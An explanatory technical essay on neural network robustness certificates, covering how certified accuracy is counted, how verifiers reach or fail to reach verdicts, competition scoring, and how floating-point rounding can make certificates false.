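# What certified accuracy and pointwise robustness certificates allow an assessor to claim

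## What a robustness certificate says about one input, and how certified accuracy is counted

A robustness certificate is a proof that a neural network gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of one particular input. Interest in such proofs goes back to about 2013, when researchers found that changes to an image too small for a viewer to notice could make a network misclassify it. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Researchers proposed many defences that stopped the known attacks but failed against better ones developed later. A certificate covers every alteration up to the stated size, so no new attack within that limit can change the network's answer for that input.

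Assessors usually run a verifier, a program that tries to prove or refute the property, on each input in a test set. They then report the certified accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier found a proof. This figure counts only proofs for inputs in the test set, whereas a safety claim usually concerns a system in use, which will receive other inputs.

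### Local robustness at one input

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. A perturbation is a change to the input from x to some x'. Its size is measured by a norm, written ‖x' − x‖. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between x and x', and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The radius ε is the largest perturbation size that a robustness statement covers.

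A classifier is locally robust at x, for radius ε, if

$$\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad f(x')=f(x).$$

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, gave an early formal version of this definition. They also defined the pointwise robustness of x as the smallest radius at which the condition fails. A certificate at radius ε shows that this radius is at least ε.

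Image classifiers usually take pixel values rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1, so a radius of 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm lets all the values change at once, each by up to two steps in either direction. A radius means little without its norm. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), an attacker who may change every feature of a network-traffic record by up to 0.05 can move the record a straight-line (ℓ2) distance of up to about 0.19 to 0.26, depending on the number of features. A certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.15 therefore doesn't cover all of that attacker's options, even though 0.15 is larger than 0.05.

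Proving local robustness is a minimisation problem. The margin is the score of the current answer minus the score of its strongest rival, and the network is locally robust at x if the smallest margin within ε of x is above zero. For example, a toy classifier with two input values and two labels has the margin 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5, which is 1.2 at x = (0.5, 0.4). If each value may move by at most ε, the margin falls most when x₁ decreases by ε and x₂ increases by ε, which lowers it by 5ε. For ε = 0.1 the smallest margin is 0.7, which proves local robustness. For ε = 0.3 it is −0.3, at the point (0.2, 0.7), which is a counterexample. The answer can first change at ε = 0.24.

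In a deep network the margin is not a straight-line function of the input, and finding its exact minimum is NP-hard, meaning that the known methods can take exponentially long in the worst case. Many verifiers therefore compute a lower bound, a number that cannot exceed the true minimum. A positive bound proves that the minimum is positive, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the minimum may still be positive. In the toy case, a crude method might return −0.2 for ε = 0.1 when the true minimum is 0.7.

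### Proof, counterexample, or neither

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) define one verification task as a network, a property and a time limit. The property might be local robustness at one image for one ε. A run can end with a proof, with a counterexample (an x' within the radius that gets a different answer), or with neither, because the verifier returned "unknown", ran out of time or crashed. In the last case, the test input is an unresolved point.

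A verifier is sound if it never reports "proved" when the property is false, so even a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given unlimited time, it would always find a proof or a counterexample. In practice, complete verifiers often cannot settle hard properties within a reasonable computing budget, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. When a verifier finds no proof, either the network is not robust at that input or the verification method is too loose to show that it is (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*).

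The two conclusive verdicts also differ in how much trust they require. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof covers too many inputs to check this way, so anyone who relies on it must trust that the verifier is sound. Certificates from random sampling ("randomized smoothing") are weaker still, since they hold only at a stated confidence level.

### Three accuracies and the order between them

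Take a test set of n inputs, each with a label: (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). Certified accuracy at radius ε is

$$\mathrm{CA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : f(x_i)=y_i \text{ and the verifier proved local robustness at } x_i \text{ for } \varepsilon\,\}.$$

Some papers call certified accuracy "verified robust accuracy" or "certified robust accuracy". Test inputs that the verifier leaves unresolved count against it. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and at which it is locally robust, whether or not anyone has proved it. The accuracy left after an attack is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a given attack, a search for adversarial examples, finds none.

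Kaulen and colleagues require every x' within the radius to get the true label y, whereas the formula above requires only that x' get the same answer as x, f(x). Certified accuracy is the same under both definitions, because x lies inside its own ball and only correctly classified inputs count toward it. The share of robust inputs can differ, because an input that gets the same wrong answer throughout its ball is robust under the formula above but not under theirs.

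On any one test set the three accuracies stand in a fixed order. If the verifier is sound, every input that counts towards certified accuracy also counts towards robust accuracy. And every input that counts towards robust accuracy survives the attack, since no attack can find an adversarial example that does not exist. So

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy after attack}.$$

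*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both a lower and an upper bound on robust accuracy for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with ε = 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The network classified 79.21% of the images correctly. It still classified 68.39% correctly under AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of attacks, and the verifier certified 65.08%. Its robust accuracy on those images therefore lies in a usefully narrow range, between 65.08% and 68.39%.

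The same paper also shows how wide the range can get. Melis and colleagues' second network, the "teacher" from which the first one learned, kept 72.41% accuracy after AutoAttack, but they list its certified accuracy as approximately zero. That entry rests on only ten images, none of which the verifier could prove robust within 1,000 seconds, even though it was a complete verifier. The teacher may well be the more robust of the two networks, but it may also be much less robust than the attack suggests, and we cannot tell which from these figures.

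### A constant answer need not be a right one

The definition of local robustness does not refer to the true label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if a model is confidently wrong at x, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy also requires the prediction to be correct, which is judged against the label someone assigned to the test point. Each test input therefore falls into one of four cases.

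| | Certified at ε | Not certified at ε |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct at x** | Every input within ε gets the test point's label. Only this case counts towards certified accuracy. | The answer at x is right. A nearby input may change it, or the proof may simply be missing. |
| **Wrong at x** | Every input within ε gets the same wrong answer. | The answer at x is wrong. Answers nearby may differ or may not. |

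*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case of the bottom-left cell, a classifier that returns the same label for every input. It has a certificate at every point but is nearly useless. On a test set with ten equally common classes, it would have certificates for 100% of the inputs and a certified accuracy of 10%.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) distinguishes absolute certified accuracy, the share of all test inputs that are both correctly answered and certified, from conditional certified accuracy, the share of certified inputs that are correctly answered. In its experiments the network estimates an angle, and an answer within 10° counts as correct. At a radius of 0.15 pixels, one baseline method had an absolute certified accuracy of 2%, while conditional certified accuracy was near 100% for every method. Quoting only the conditional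 figure would make a method that certifies almost no inputs look excellent.

Inputs have no labels once a system is in use, so nobody can tell whether one belongs in the top or bottom row of the table. The system can still compute a certificate for each new input, but the certificate shows only that the answer is stable. Cullen and colleagues add that the new input may itself be an adversarial example. The certificate would then show that the attacker's chosen answer is stable.

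The top-left cell also implicitly assumes that the label of x is correct for every x' in the ball. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out that evaluators assume this because they often do not know the neighbours' true labels. The assumption is usually harmless at a small radius but can fail at a large one. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes 100 images altered within ε = 0.4 with the aim of changing what a human sees in them. A network with a certified defence kept the original test label on 96% of them. Keeping that label was an error wherever the alteration changed what the human judges saw, but some alterations did not, so not all of the 96% are errors.

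### Ten images, counted through

Suppose an assessor runs a sound verifier and a separate attack on ten labelled images at one radius.

| Images | Network's answer | Verifier's verdict | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | proof | finds nothing |
| 5–6 | right | unresolved | finds nothing |
| 7 | right | counterexample | finds nothing |
| 8 | right | counterexample | succeeds |
| 9 | wrong | proof | not needed |
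| 10 | wrong | counterexample | not needed |

The network classifies eight of the ten images correctly, so its ordinary accuracy is 80%. The verifier certified five images, but the network misclassifies one of them, image 9, so certified accuracy is 4/10. In the four-case table, four images are correct and certified, four are correct and not certified, one is wrong and certified, and one is wrong and not certified. Four of the five certified images are correct, so conditional certified accuracy is 4/5.

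The model still classifies images 1 to 7 correctly after the attack, so its accuracy after attack is 7/10 and its robust accuracy on these ten images is between 4/10 and 7/10. The verifier found a counterexample for image 7 that the attack had missed, which lowers the upper limit to 6/10. The true figure is 4/10, 5/10 or 6/10, depending on whether images 5 and 6 are robust, which is unknown.

Now suppose image 9 was mislabeled and the network's prediction was correct. Fixing the label raises certified accuracy to 5/10 without changing any proof.

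### From proofs at points to a claim about a system

Few people care about these ten images for their own sake. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that designers would ideally understand local robustness around all "relevant" inputs. One could try to prove a property over a whole input domain (global robustness), but the usual approach uses the test set and has three steps, each with its own premises.

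1. **From verdicts to a test-set figure.** This step is counting. It needs a sound verifier, a match between the network that the verifier analysed and the network that will run, and correct labels on the test points. Granted these, certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy for that test set.

2. **From the test set to the population.** The population is the distribution of labelled inputs from which the test set is supposed to come, and robust accuracy in the population is a probability: the chance that a fresh input is one the network classifies correctly and is locally robust at. The premise is that the test inputs are independent random draws from the population and that nobody used them to build or choose the network. Bastani and colleagues make the random-draw part explicit when they estimate how often robustness fails. Without a premise of this kind the step has no support.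 *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023) proves that there are networks one can certify on the training and validation data with no guarantee that the certificates carry over to future samples.

3. **From the population to operation.** This step needs inputs in use to occur with the same probabilities as in the population; engineers call the probabilities in use the operational profile. It also needs the perturbations that occur in use to stay within the stated norm and radius, and the true label to stay constant within that radius. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, prove what follows if all this holds. An input that the network classifies correctly, and at which it is certified, keeps its answer under any allowed perturbation, and the answer stays right because the true label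 has not moved. Accuracy under any such perturbation is therefore at least the certified accuracy in the population. That is still a result about the classifier. A claim about the whole deployed system needs one more premise, which connects the classifier's answers to what the rest of the system does with them.

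## Proofs at test points and the verdicts that stay open

Certified accuracy counts unresolved points as failures. Other ways of counting them give quite different figures and can change which of two networks looks better. Because of how verifiers work, the unresolved points also aren't a random sample of the test set.

### How a verifier reaches a verdict

Most verifiers first try the methods that need little compute. They run an attack to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, they try a proof by bound propagation, and if that fails, they split the problem into smaller pieces and work on each one.

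Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's output, and ends with a lower bound on the margin. For example, suppose a toy network with one input x is tested at x = 0.5 with ε = 0.1. Its two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x − 0.5) and h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − x), are ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. Its margin is 0.15 − h₁ − h₂.

Since x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, each hidden unit lies between 0 and 0.1. The margin is therefore at least 0.15 − 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.05. This bound is negative, so it does not prove that the margin stays positive. The true minimum is 0.05, because h₁ and h₂ are never both positive, which simple interval arithmetic does not account for.

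Better methods keep some of this information. CROWN, the technique behind the verifier α,β-CROWN, bounds each unit between straight lines instead of fixed limits. In the toy network, h₁ is at most (x − 0.4)/2 and h₂ is at most (0.6 − x)/2. These limits add up to 0.1 for every x, so the margin is at least 0.05, which is its true minimum. In a deep network, the lines fit less well, and the slack builds up from one layer to the next.

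If the bound is still inconclusive, the verifier can split the set of inputs and bound each part separately, because bounds are usually tighter on a smaller part. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes this combination, called branch and bound, as the way to turn an incomplete method into a complete verifier. In the toy network, splitting at x = 0.5 lets even interval arithmetic prove that the whole range is safe. On the upper half h₂ is zero, so the margin is at least 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05, and the lower half gives the same bound because h₁ is zero there.

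*Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes the general loop, which picks an open part, splits it, bounds the pieces and discards every piece whose lower bound is positive. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) lists three ways the loop can end: no open part remains, which is a proof; some part yields a valid counterexample; or time runs out. For the toy network with ε = 0.2, the loop would end in a counterexample, since the margin at x = 0.7 is −0.05.

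### Which points stay open

Verifiers for ReLU networks often split on the hidden units. A unit whose input might be positive or negative within the radius gives two cases, so k such units can give up to 2ᵏ combinations, which is more than a billion when k is 30. A verifier rarely has to check them all, because a positive lower bound on the margin at an early branch of the search rules out counterexamples in every combination under that branch. If the true minimum margin is large, even a loose bound is positive, so the search ends early. If it is well below zero, there are usually many counterexamples and an attack finds one quickly. Verification is slow when the minimum margin is close to zero.

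For example, the toy network's answer stays the same for every radius below 0.15, but interval arithmetic without splitting proves this only for radii below 0.075. From 0.075 up to 0.15, that method leaves the verdict open.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, found the same pattern on real networks. They queried the same images at many radii, and many queries ran out of time or memory. They attribute this to the difficulty of radii close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. If a point stays open at a given ε, that ε is therefore likely to be close to the point's boundary, but the verdict doesn't show on which side.

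Results from the 2026 verification competition give some idea of how much splitting helps. One entrant, SuperSimple, runs only an attack and bound propagation. Ladner and colleagues report that it found 11 counterexamples and no proofs on a benchmark of 60 image-classification tasks chosen to include many hard ones. α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound, also found 11 counterexamples and proved 27 tasks.

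### Limits on test-set robust accuracy

Suppose the test set has n points and the network misclassifies M of them. Of the points it classifies correctly, the verifier proves V robust, finds counterexamples for R, and leaves U unresolved. Every point belongs to exactly one of these groups, so V + R + U + M = n.

All V points are robust if the verifier is sound. None of the R or M points count towards robust accuracy. Some unknown number of the U points do, anywhere from none to all of them. So

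$$\frac{V}{n}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy on the test set}\;\le\;\frac{V+U}{n}.$$

The lower limit is the certified accuracy. The upper limit is ordinary accuracy minus R/n, the share of points that the network classifies correctly but that have a counterexample. The verdicts alone can't narrow the interval further, because they are compatible with every value in it. In the ten-image example above, V was 4 and U was 2, so the interval ran from 4/10 to 6/10.

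More computing time can only narrow the interval. Each proof for an open point raises the lower limit by 1/n, and each counterexample lowers the upper limit by 1/n.

Ladner and colleagues report a run in which α,β-CROWN tried to verify 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The classifiers came out of certified training, a family of methods that train a network so that verifiers can prove more about it. They form three pairs, each with a convolutional network called CNN-7 and a wider version of it. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. All the radii are in the ℓ∞ norm. The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it.

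| Images and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
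| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The last column takes all the timeouts as U, which assumes that they fell on correctly classified images. Ladner and colleagues don't say whether they did. It seems likely, because if the property is defined using the true label, a single run of the network is enough to show that a misclassified image is a counterexample. If some timeouts did fall on misclassified images, the upper limits in the table are higher than necessary but still valid. Points that the verifier left open for other reasons, such as a crash, would be a worse problem, because they also belong in U and would raise the upper limits, but the published figures list only timeouts.

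On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the certified accuracy of CNN-7 is 5.76 points higher than that of the wide network. This does not show that CNN-7 is more robust, because the two networks' ranges of possible robust accuracy overlap over most of their length. On these 10,000 images, CNN-7 could be better by as much as 12.34 points or worse by as much as 8.57.

An assessor can tell from certified figures which of two networks is more robust on a test set only if one network's lead in certified accuracy is larger than the other's unresolved share. Here the lead is 5.76 points, but the wide network's unresolved share is 14.33. The other two pairs also fall short, though by less. At 8/255 the lead is 0.89 points and the unresolved share is 1.32, and on TinyImageNet the wide network leads by 0.54 points while CNN-7 has 2.36% unresolved. All three comparisons remain open even after a strong verifier spent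 up to 1,000 seconds on each image.

### Four ways to count an unresolved point

An assessor who needs a single number must decide what to do with U, and the choice makes a large difference for the first pair of networks.

| Treatment of unresolved points | Formula | CNN-7 | Wide CNN-7 | What the assessor can state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | V/n | 66.04% | 60.28% | At least this share of the test images is correctly classified and robust. |
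| Count as successes | (V+U)/n | 72.62% | 74.61% | At most this share is correctly classified and robust. |
| Drop from the denominator | V/(n−U) | 70.7% | 70.4% | Among the images that have a verdict, this share is correctly classified and robust. |
| Report separately | V/n and U/n | 66.04%, with 6.58% open | 60.28%, with 14.33% open | Both limits, and how far apart they are. |

CNN-7 wins clearly if unresolved points are failures, loses if they are successes, and ties if the assessor drops them.

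Counting open verdicts as failures is the usual convention, and it is the only one of the first three that gives a guaranteed minimum. Its drawback when comparing networks is that it penalises those that are hard to verify. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, improved robustness in most of the cases that Bosman and colleagues studied, but it also made verification harder. For one small network trained on handwritten digits, the number of queries that timed out was 69 times higher after one form of adversarial training and 59 times higher after another. Certified training tends to make verification easier. A comparison of certified accuracies across training methods therefore reflects both how robust each network is and how easily a verifier can prove it.

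Counting unresolved points as successes gives an upper limit, and presenting the figure as anything else is misleading. Here it means that nobody found a counterexample for 74.61% of the images, which is a claim an attack can support. An assessor who called this certified accuracy would be claiming proofs for 1,433 images that are still unresolved.

Dropping the unresolved images and reporting V/(n−U) gives the right estimate for the whole test set only if those images are correct and robust at the same rate as the others. The others probably include every misclassified image. If all the timeouts fell on correctly classified images, then among the correctly classified images with a verdict, 85.8% are robust for CNN-7 and 84.9% for the wide network. Applying those rates to the unresolved images gives an estimated robust accuracy of 71.7% for CNN-7 and 72.4% for the wide network, so the order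 flips.

The result of the comparison depends on this unknown rate. If the open points of both networks are robust at the same rate, the wide network is ahead only if that rate is above about 74%. Neither 70% nor 85% is a well-supported guess, because both figures come from points the verifier could settle, many of them easily, while the open points are mostly borderline.

Dropping open images can also give a weaker verifier a higher figure. Suppose a verifier found the same 6,604 proofs for CNN-7 but never looked for counterexamples among correctly classified images. Every correctly classified image without a proof would then stay open, and dropping those images would leave 6,604 successes and 1,646 misclassified images, or 80.0%. The network and the proofs are the same, but the figure rises by more than nine points because the verifier skipped the search for counterexamples.

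Bosman and colleagues found that many of their CIFAR-10 images were unsolvable. They chose not to add more images merely because these could be verified, since that would bias the results towards easily verifiable images.

Reporting V/n and U/n separately avoids these problems and requires one extra number. The reader can then calculate either limit and see whether a comparison between two networks is settled. Reporting R/n as well helps the reader distinguish failures of the network, shown by counterexamples, from timeouts in the verification run.

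### The same network under a different verifier or time limit

Robust accuracy on a given test set depends only on the network, the images and the radius, but certified accuracy also depends on the verifier, its settings, the hardware and the time limit. The choice of verifier can make a large difference. On Ladner and colleagues' benchmark of 60 hard tasks, drawn from the six networks in the table above, α,β-CROWN proved 27, Vibecheck 22, NeuralSAT 16, PyRAT 6 and several others none.

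The number of tasks a verifier settles also depends on the time limit. The proposer of that benchmark first ran α,β-CROWN on the tasks with the 1,000-second limit, then chose 42 that it had settled and 18 that had timed out. In the competition, which allowed an average of 360 seconds per task, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60.

As verifiers improve over the years, they settle checks that once timed out. One of the oldest benchmarks consists of 186 properties of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. When researchers first ran these checks, some took seconds or days, and others never finished. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each.

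A small change inside the verifier can sometimes settle verdicts that would otherwise stay open. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) compared a new rule for choosing where to split next with an older one. For one property, checked on 34 networks with a three-hour limit for each, the older rule left four networks unresolved and the new rule left two.

Memory can limit verification as much as time does. In one set of 107,495 queries on small digit classifiers, Bosman and colleagues counted 3,432 that timed out and 6,205 that ran out of memory. An assessor running the same verifier on a machine with more memory might well have got more verdicts.

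A network can be made harder to verify without changing any of its outputs. Relusplitter, a tool that supplied another of the 2026 benchmarks, rewrites a network into an equivalent one in which more hidden units can be either positive or negative within the radius. Both networks have the same robust accuracy, but a verifier with a fixed time limit may certify fewer points on the rewritten one.

This makes published figures hard to compare unless they come with the conditions of the run. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) point out in *CTBench* that papers on certified training often use different certification methods, different training schedules and poorly tuned settings, so a higher certified accuracy in one paper may not come from a better training algorithm. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) reports the kind of detail a reader needs: the time limit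 (two hours for most properties), the memory limit (20 GB) and the processor (one core of a named model).

An assessor can always get more verdicts by raising the time limit, but nobody knows in advance how many. The 1,433 timeouts on the wide CIFAR-10 network took about 1.4 million seconds, or 16.6 days if one machine runs them in turn. Doubling the limit could add as much time again.

### What competition scores measure

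Verification competitions score the verifiers, so their scores are not evidence about the networks. In the 2026 competition a verifier earned 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample, got 0 for a timeout, a crash or "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong result. The organisers then rescaled the totals so that the best verifier on each benchmark scored 100. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the same scheme for 2025, when the organisers stopped giving extra points for speed.

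The penalty is there to discourage guessing. If a verifier's guess is right with probability p, its expected score is 10p − 150(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 93.75%. Below that, "unknown" is the better answer. On a benchmark of 21 tasks about image generation, the entrant SobolBox gave 19 correct answers, but two penalties took its total to −110 points and its score to 0. Another entrant, nnenum, gave one correct answer, left 20 tasks open and scored 5. (How often verifiers give wrong verdicts, and how anyone finds out, is the subject of the next section.)

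This is a sensible way to grade verifiers, since a false proof does far more harm than a missing one. But the score doesn't measure how robust the networks are, because a counterexample earns as many points as a proof. A verifier can get full marks on a network that fails almost every check. On one benchmark of 180 image-classification tasks, Vibecheck scored the full 100 with 25 proofs and 127 counterexamples.

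The share of tasks that a verifier proves in a competition isn't a certified accuracy either, because the organisers want tasks that separate good verifiers from weak ones. For a benchmark built on photographs in 100 classes, the proposers removed every image that basic CROWN could verify. α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the 200 remaining tasks. The networks' certified accuracy on a random sample of images could be higher than 63.5%, because the filter removed easy proofs, or lower, because the benchmark kept only a small proportion of tasks with counterexamples.

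### A critical radius for each input

All the figures so far depend on one chosen radius, ε. A point whose robustness limit is just above ε counts the same as one that could withstand a perturbation five times as large. Bosman and colleagues propose measuring the limit for each input instead. They call it the critical ε, which is essentially the pointwise robustness defined earlier, and look at how it is distributed over many inputs.

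Finding the critical ε takes a series of ordinary verification queries. A proof at one radius covers every smaller radius, and a counterexample rules out every larger one, so each verdict narrows the range. If every query gets an answer, halving the range each time searches 200 candidate radii in at most eight queries. Timeouts disrupt this search because an unanswered query doesn't show which half to search next. Running one query at a time, Bosman and colleagues needed an average of 12.68 queries per image and a maximum of 74. Running two in parallel reduced these figures to 11.78 and 19.

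The search ends with two numbers for each input, the largest radius with a proof and the smallest radius with a counterexample. If the verifier proves robustness at 0.003 and finds a counterexample at 0.005, the critical ε lies between them. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a search that also uses the counterexample's distance from the input. If a query at radius 0.1 finds a counterexample 0.06 away, the upper limit drops to 0.06.

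Plotting these numbers for a whole test set extends the interval from V/n to (V+U)/n to every radius ε on the grid. The lower limit is the share of inputs with a proof at ε or beyond, and the upper limit is the share whose smallest counterexample radius is above ε. Bosman and colleagues divide by the number of correctly classified inputs, not all n, so their percentages must be multiplied by the network's ordinary accuracy to give certified accuracies. For the wide CIFAR-10 network above, 60.28% of all images is 70.6% of the correctly classified ones.

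The curves can show differences between networks that a test at a single radius misses. Bosman and colleagues compared 12 conventionally trained classifiers of handwritten digits, using up to 100 training images and 100 test images for each. On the training images at ε = 0.012, a radius that other researchers often use, one network was robust on 100% of its correctly classified images and another on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%. An assessor who tested only at 0.012 would have picked the network that was less robust to larger perturbations.

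Robustness also varies a lot between networks on the same input. For test images, the average rank correlation between the critical ε values of two networks was 0.39 (1 would mean that both networks rank the images in the same order). If some inputs matter more than others, an assessor can learn only a little about their robustness on one network by measuring it on another.

The method still leaves some points unresolved. It worked well for the 12 digit classifiers, where unanswered queries left a gap between the two limits in only 61 of 2,301 searches. For larger or adversarially trained networks, the gaps were common and often wide. One adversarially trained traffic-sign classifier had a gap for every test image, averaging 0.048, or about 12 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. For some CIFAR-10 networks, the verifier settled no queries on more than half of the images. Bosman and colleagues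 excluded those networks from further analysis and accept that distributions of this quality don't support general statements.

They also suggest that a few inputs would be enough to estimate the whole distribution of critical ε values, including the share of inputs with very small ones, if the distribution's shape were known. For 11 of the 12 digit classifiers, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the values follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. I think this evidence is too weak to justify estimating the distribution from so few inputs.

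With 100 images, this kind of test usually rejects the hypothesis only if the two cumulative curves differ somewhere by at least about 14 percentage points, so it can miss substantial errors among the least robust inputs. Most of the adversarially trained networks didn't fit the log-normal shape anyway.

*Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, reduces the distribution to a different single number. The assessor chooses a tolerated failure rate σ, say 5%, and the robustness margin is the radius at which the network is still robust on 95% of correctly classified inputs. In the paper's experiments, reliably telling which of two networks had the larger margin took about 200 images with no assumption about the distribution's shape, and about 100 with the log-normal assumption.

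Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that σ is easier to choose than ε, because engineers already work with acceptable failure rates and few know what a sensible ε would be. That helps when ranking networks, but to make a claim about a system in use, the assessor still has to find out how large the perturbations to its inputs will be. A margin of 0.02 is reassuring only if they stay below 0.02. The margin also leaves out misclassified inputs, so a network that gets half its inputs wrong can still have a large margin. The assessor therefore has to report ordinary accuracy alongside it.

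## Tests of the verifiers themselves

The lower bound V/n on robust accuracy holds only if the verifier is sound and analysed the same network that will run. The verdicts alone can't confirm either condition, so the evidence has to come from testing the verifier.

### Exact proofs and rounded networks

Computers run neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number to a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after almost every operation. In the common format float32, rounding can change each result by up to about one part in 17 million. But most verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with exact real numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum among them.

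For example, suppose a toy network runs on a machine that keeps three significant digits. Its first layer adds 100 to the input x, its second subtracts 100, and the margin is the result minus 0.3. In exact arithmetic the two layers cancel, so the margin is x − 0.3. At x = 0.7 with ε = 0.3, the smallest margin is 0.1, so a verifier can correctly prove that the exact network is robust.

On the machine, 100.7 rounds to 101, so the margin at x = 0.7 is 0.7. But at x = 0.4, which is within the certified radius, 100.4 rounds to 100. Subtracting 100 leaves zero, so the margin is −0.3 and the network, as run on the machine, gives a different answer.

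Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, gave an early demonstration that rounding errors can make real verifiers wrong. They found counterexamples to a complete verifier's robustness claims about a pretrained network. According to Murray, they looked for inputs almost exactly ε from the decision boundary, where a tiny rounding error can change the answer. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier return wrong results. They conclude that a reliable verifier must model rounding accurately, or overestimate it, both in the network and in its own calculations.

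Later attacks, which Murray summarises, exploited both places. Jin and colleagues showed that rounding inside a certifier can make it report too large a radius, and found adversarial examples within that radius. Szász and colleagues altered networks so that they misbehave only in a particular execution environment, such as one that adds numbers in a different order.

### How much certified accuracy rounding costs

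Murray tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that has a machine-checked proof of correctness and calculates with exact fractions. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. It certifies an input x if the margin at x is larger than Lε. L usually overstates the change, so the slack might have been enough to absorb rounding errors.

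Murray searched for false certificates for three image classifiers and stopped after finding 30 for each. These certificates had tiny radii, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii that researchers normally use for these classifiers, an attack on the certified test images found no false certificates.

Murray then tampered with the weights of a handwritten-digit classifier using the same trick as in the toy network, adding a million to every unit of the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The attack refuted 24 of those certificates. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with similar tampering, it refuted 370, or 7.9% of that classifier's certificates. More certificates could be false, because an attack can miss counterexamples.

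Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin:

$$\text{margin at }x\;-\;L\varepsilon\;-\;(E_{\text{centre}}+E_{\text{ball}})\;>\;0.$$

Here the margin at x is the one the network computes when it runs, including rounding error. E_centre bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E_ball bounds it at every input within ε of x. The proof needs both because L applies only to the exact network. It uses E_centre to bound the exact margin at x from the computed one, L to bound the exact margin at a nearby input x', and E_ball to bound the computed margin at x'.

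This check rejected every certificate that the attacks had refuted, but it also rejected others, so certified accuracy fell. The table gives the results for six classifiers in float32. For the last column, Murray also ran each network at higher precision to measure its rounding errors, which allows tighter limits.

| Task | Certified accuracy, ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measured errors |
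|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing images (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

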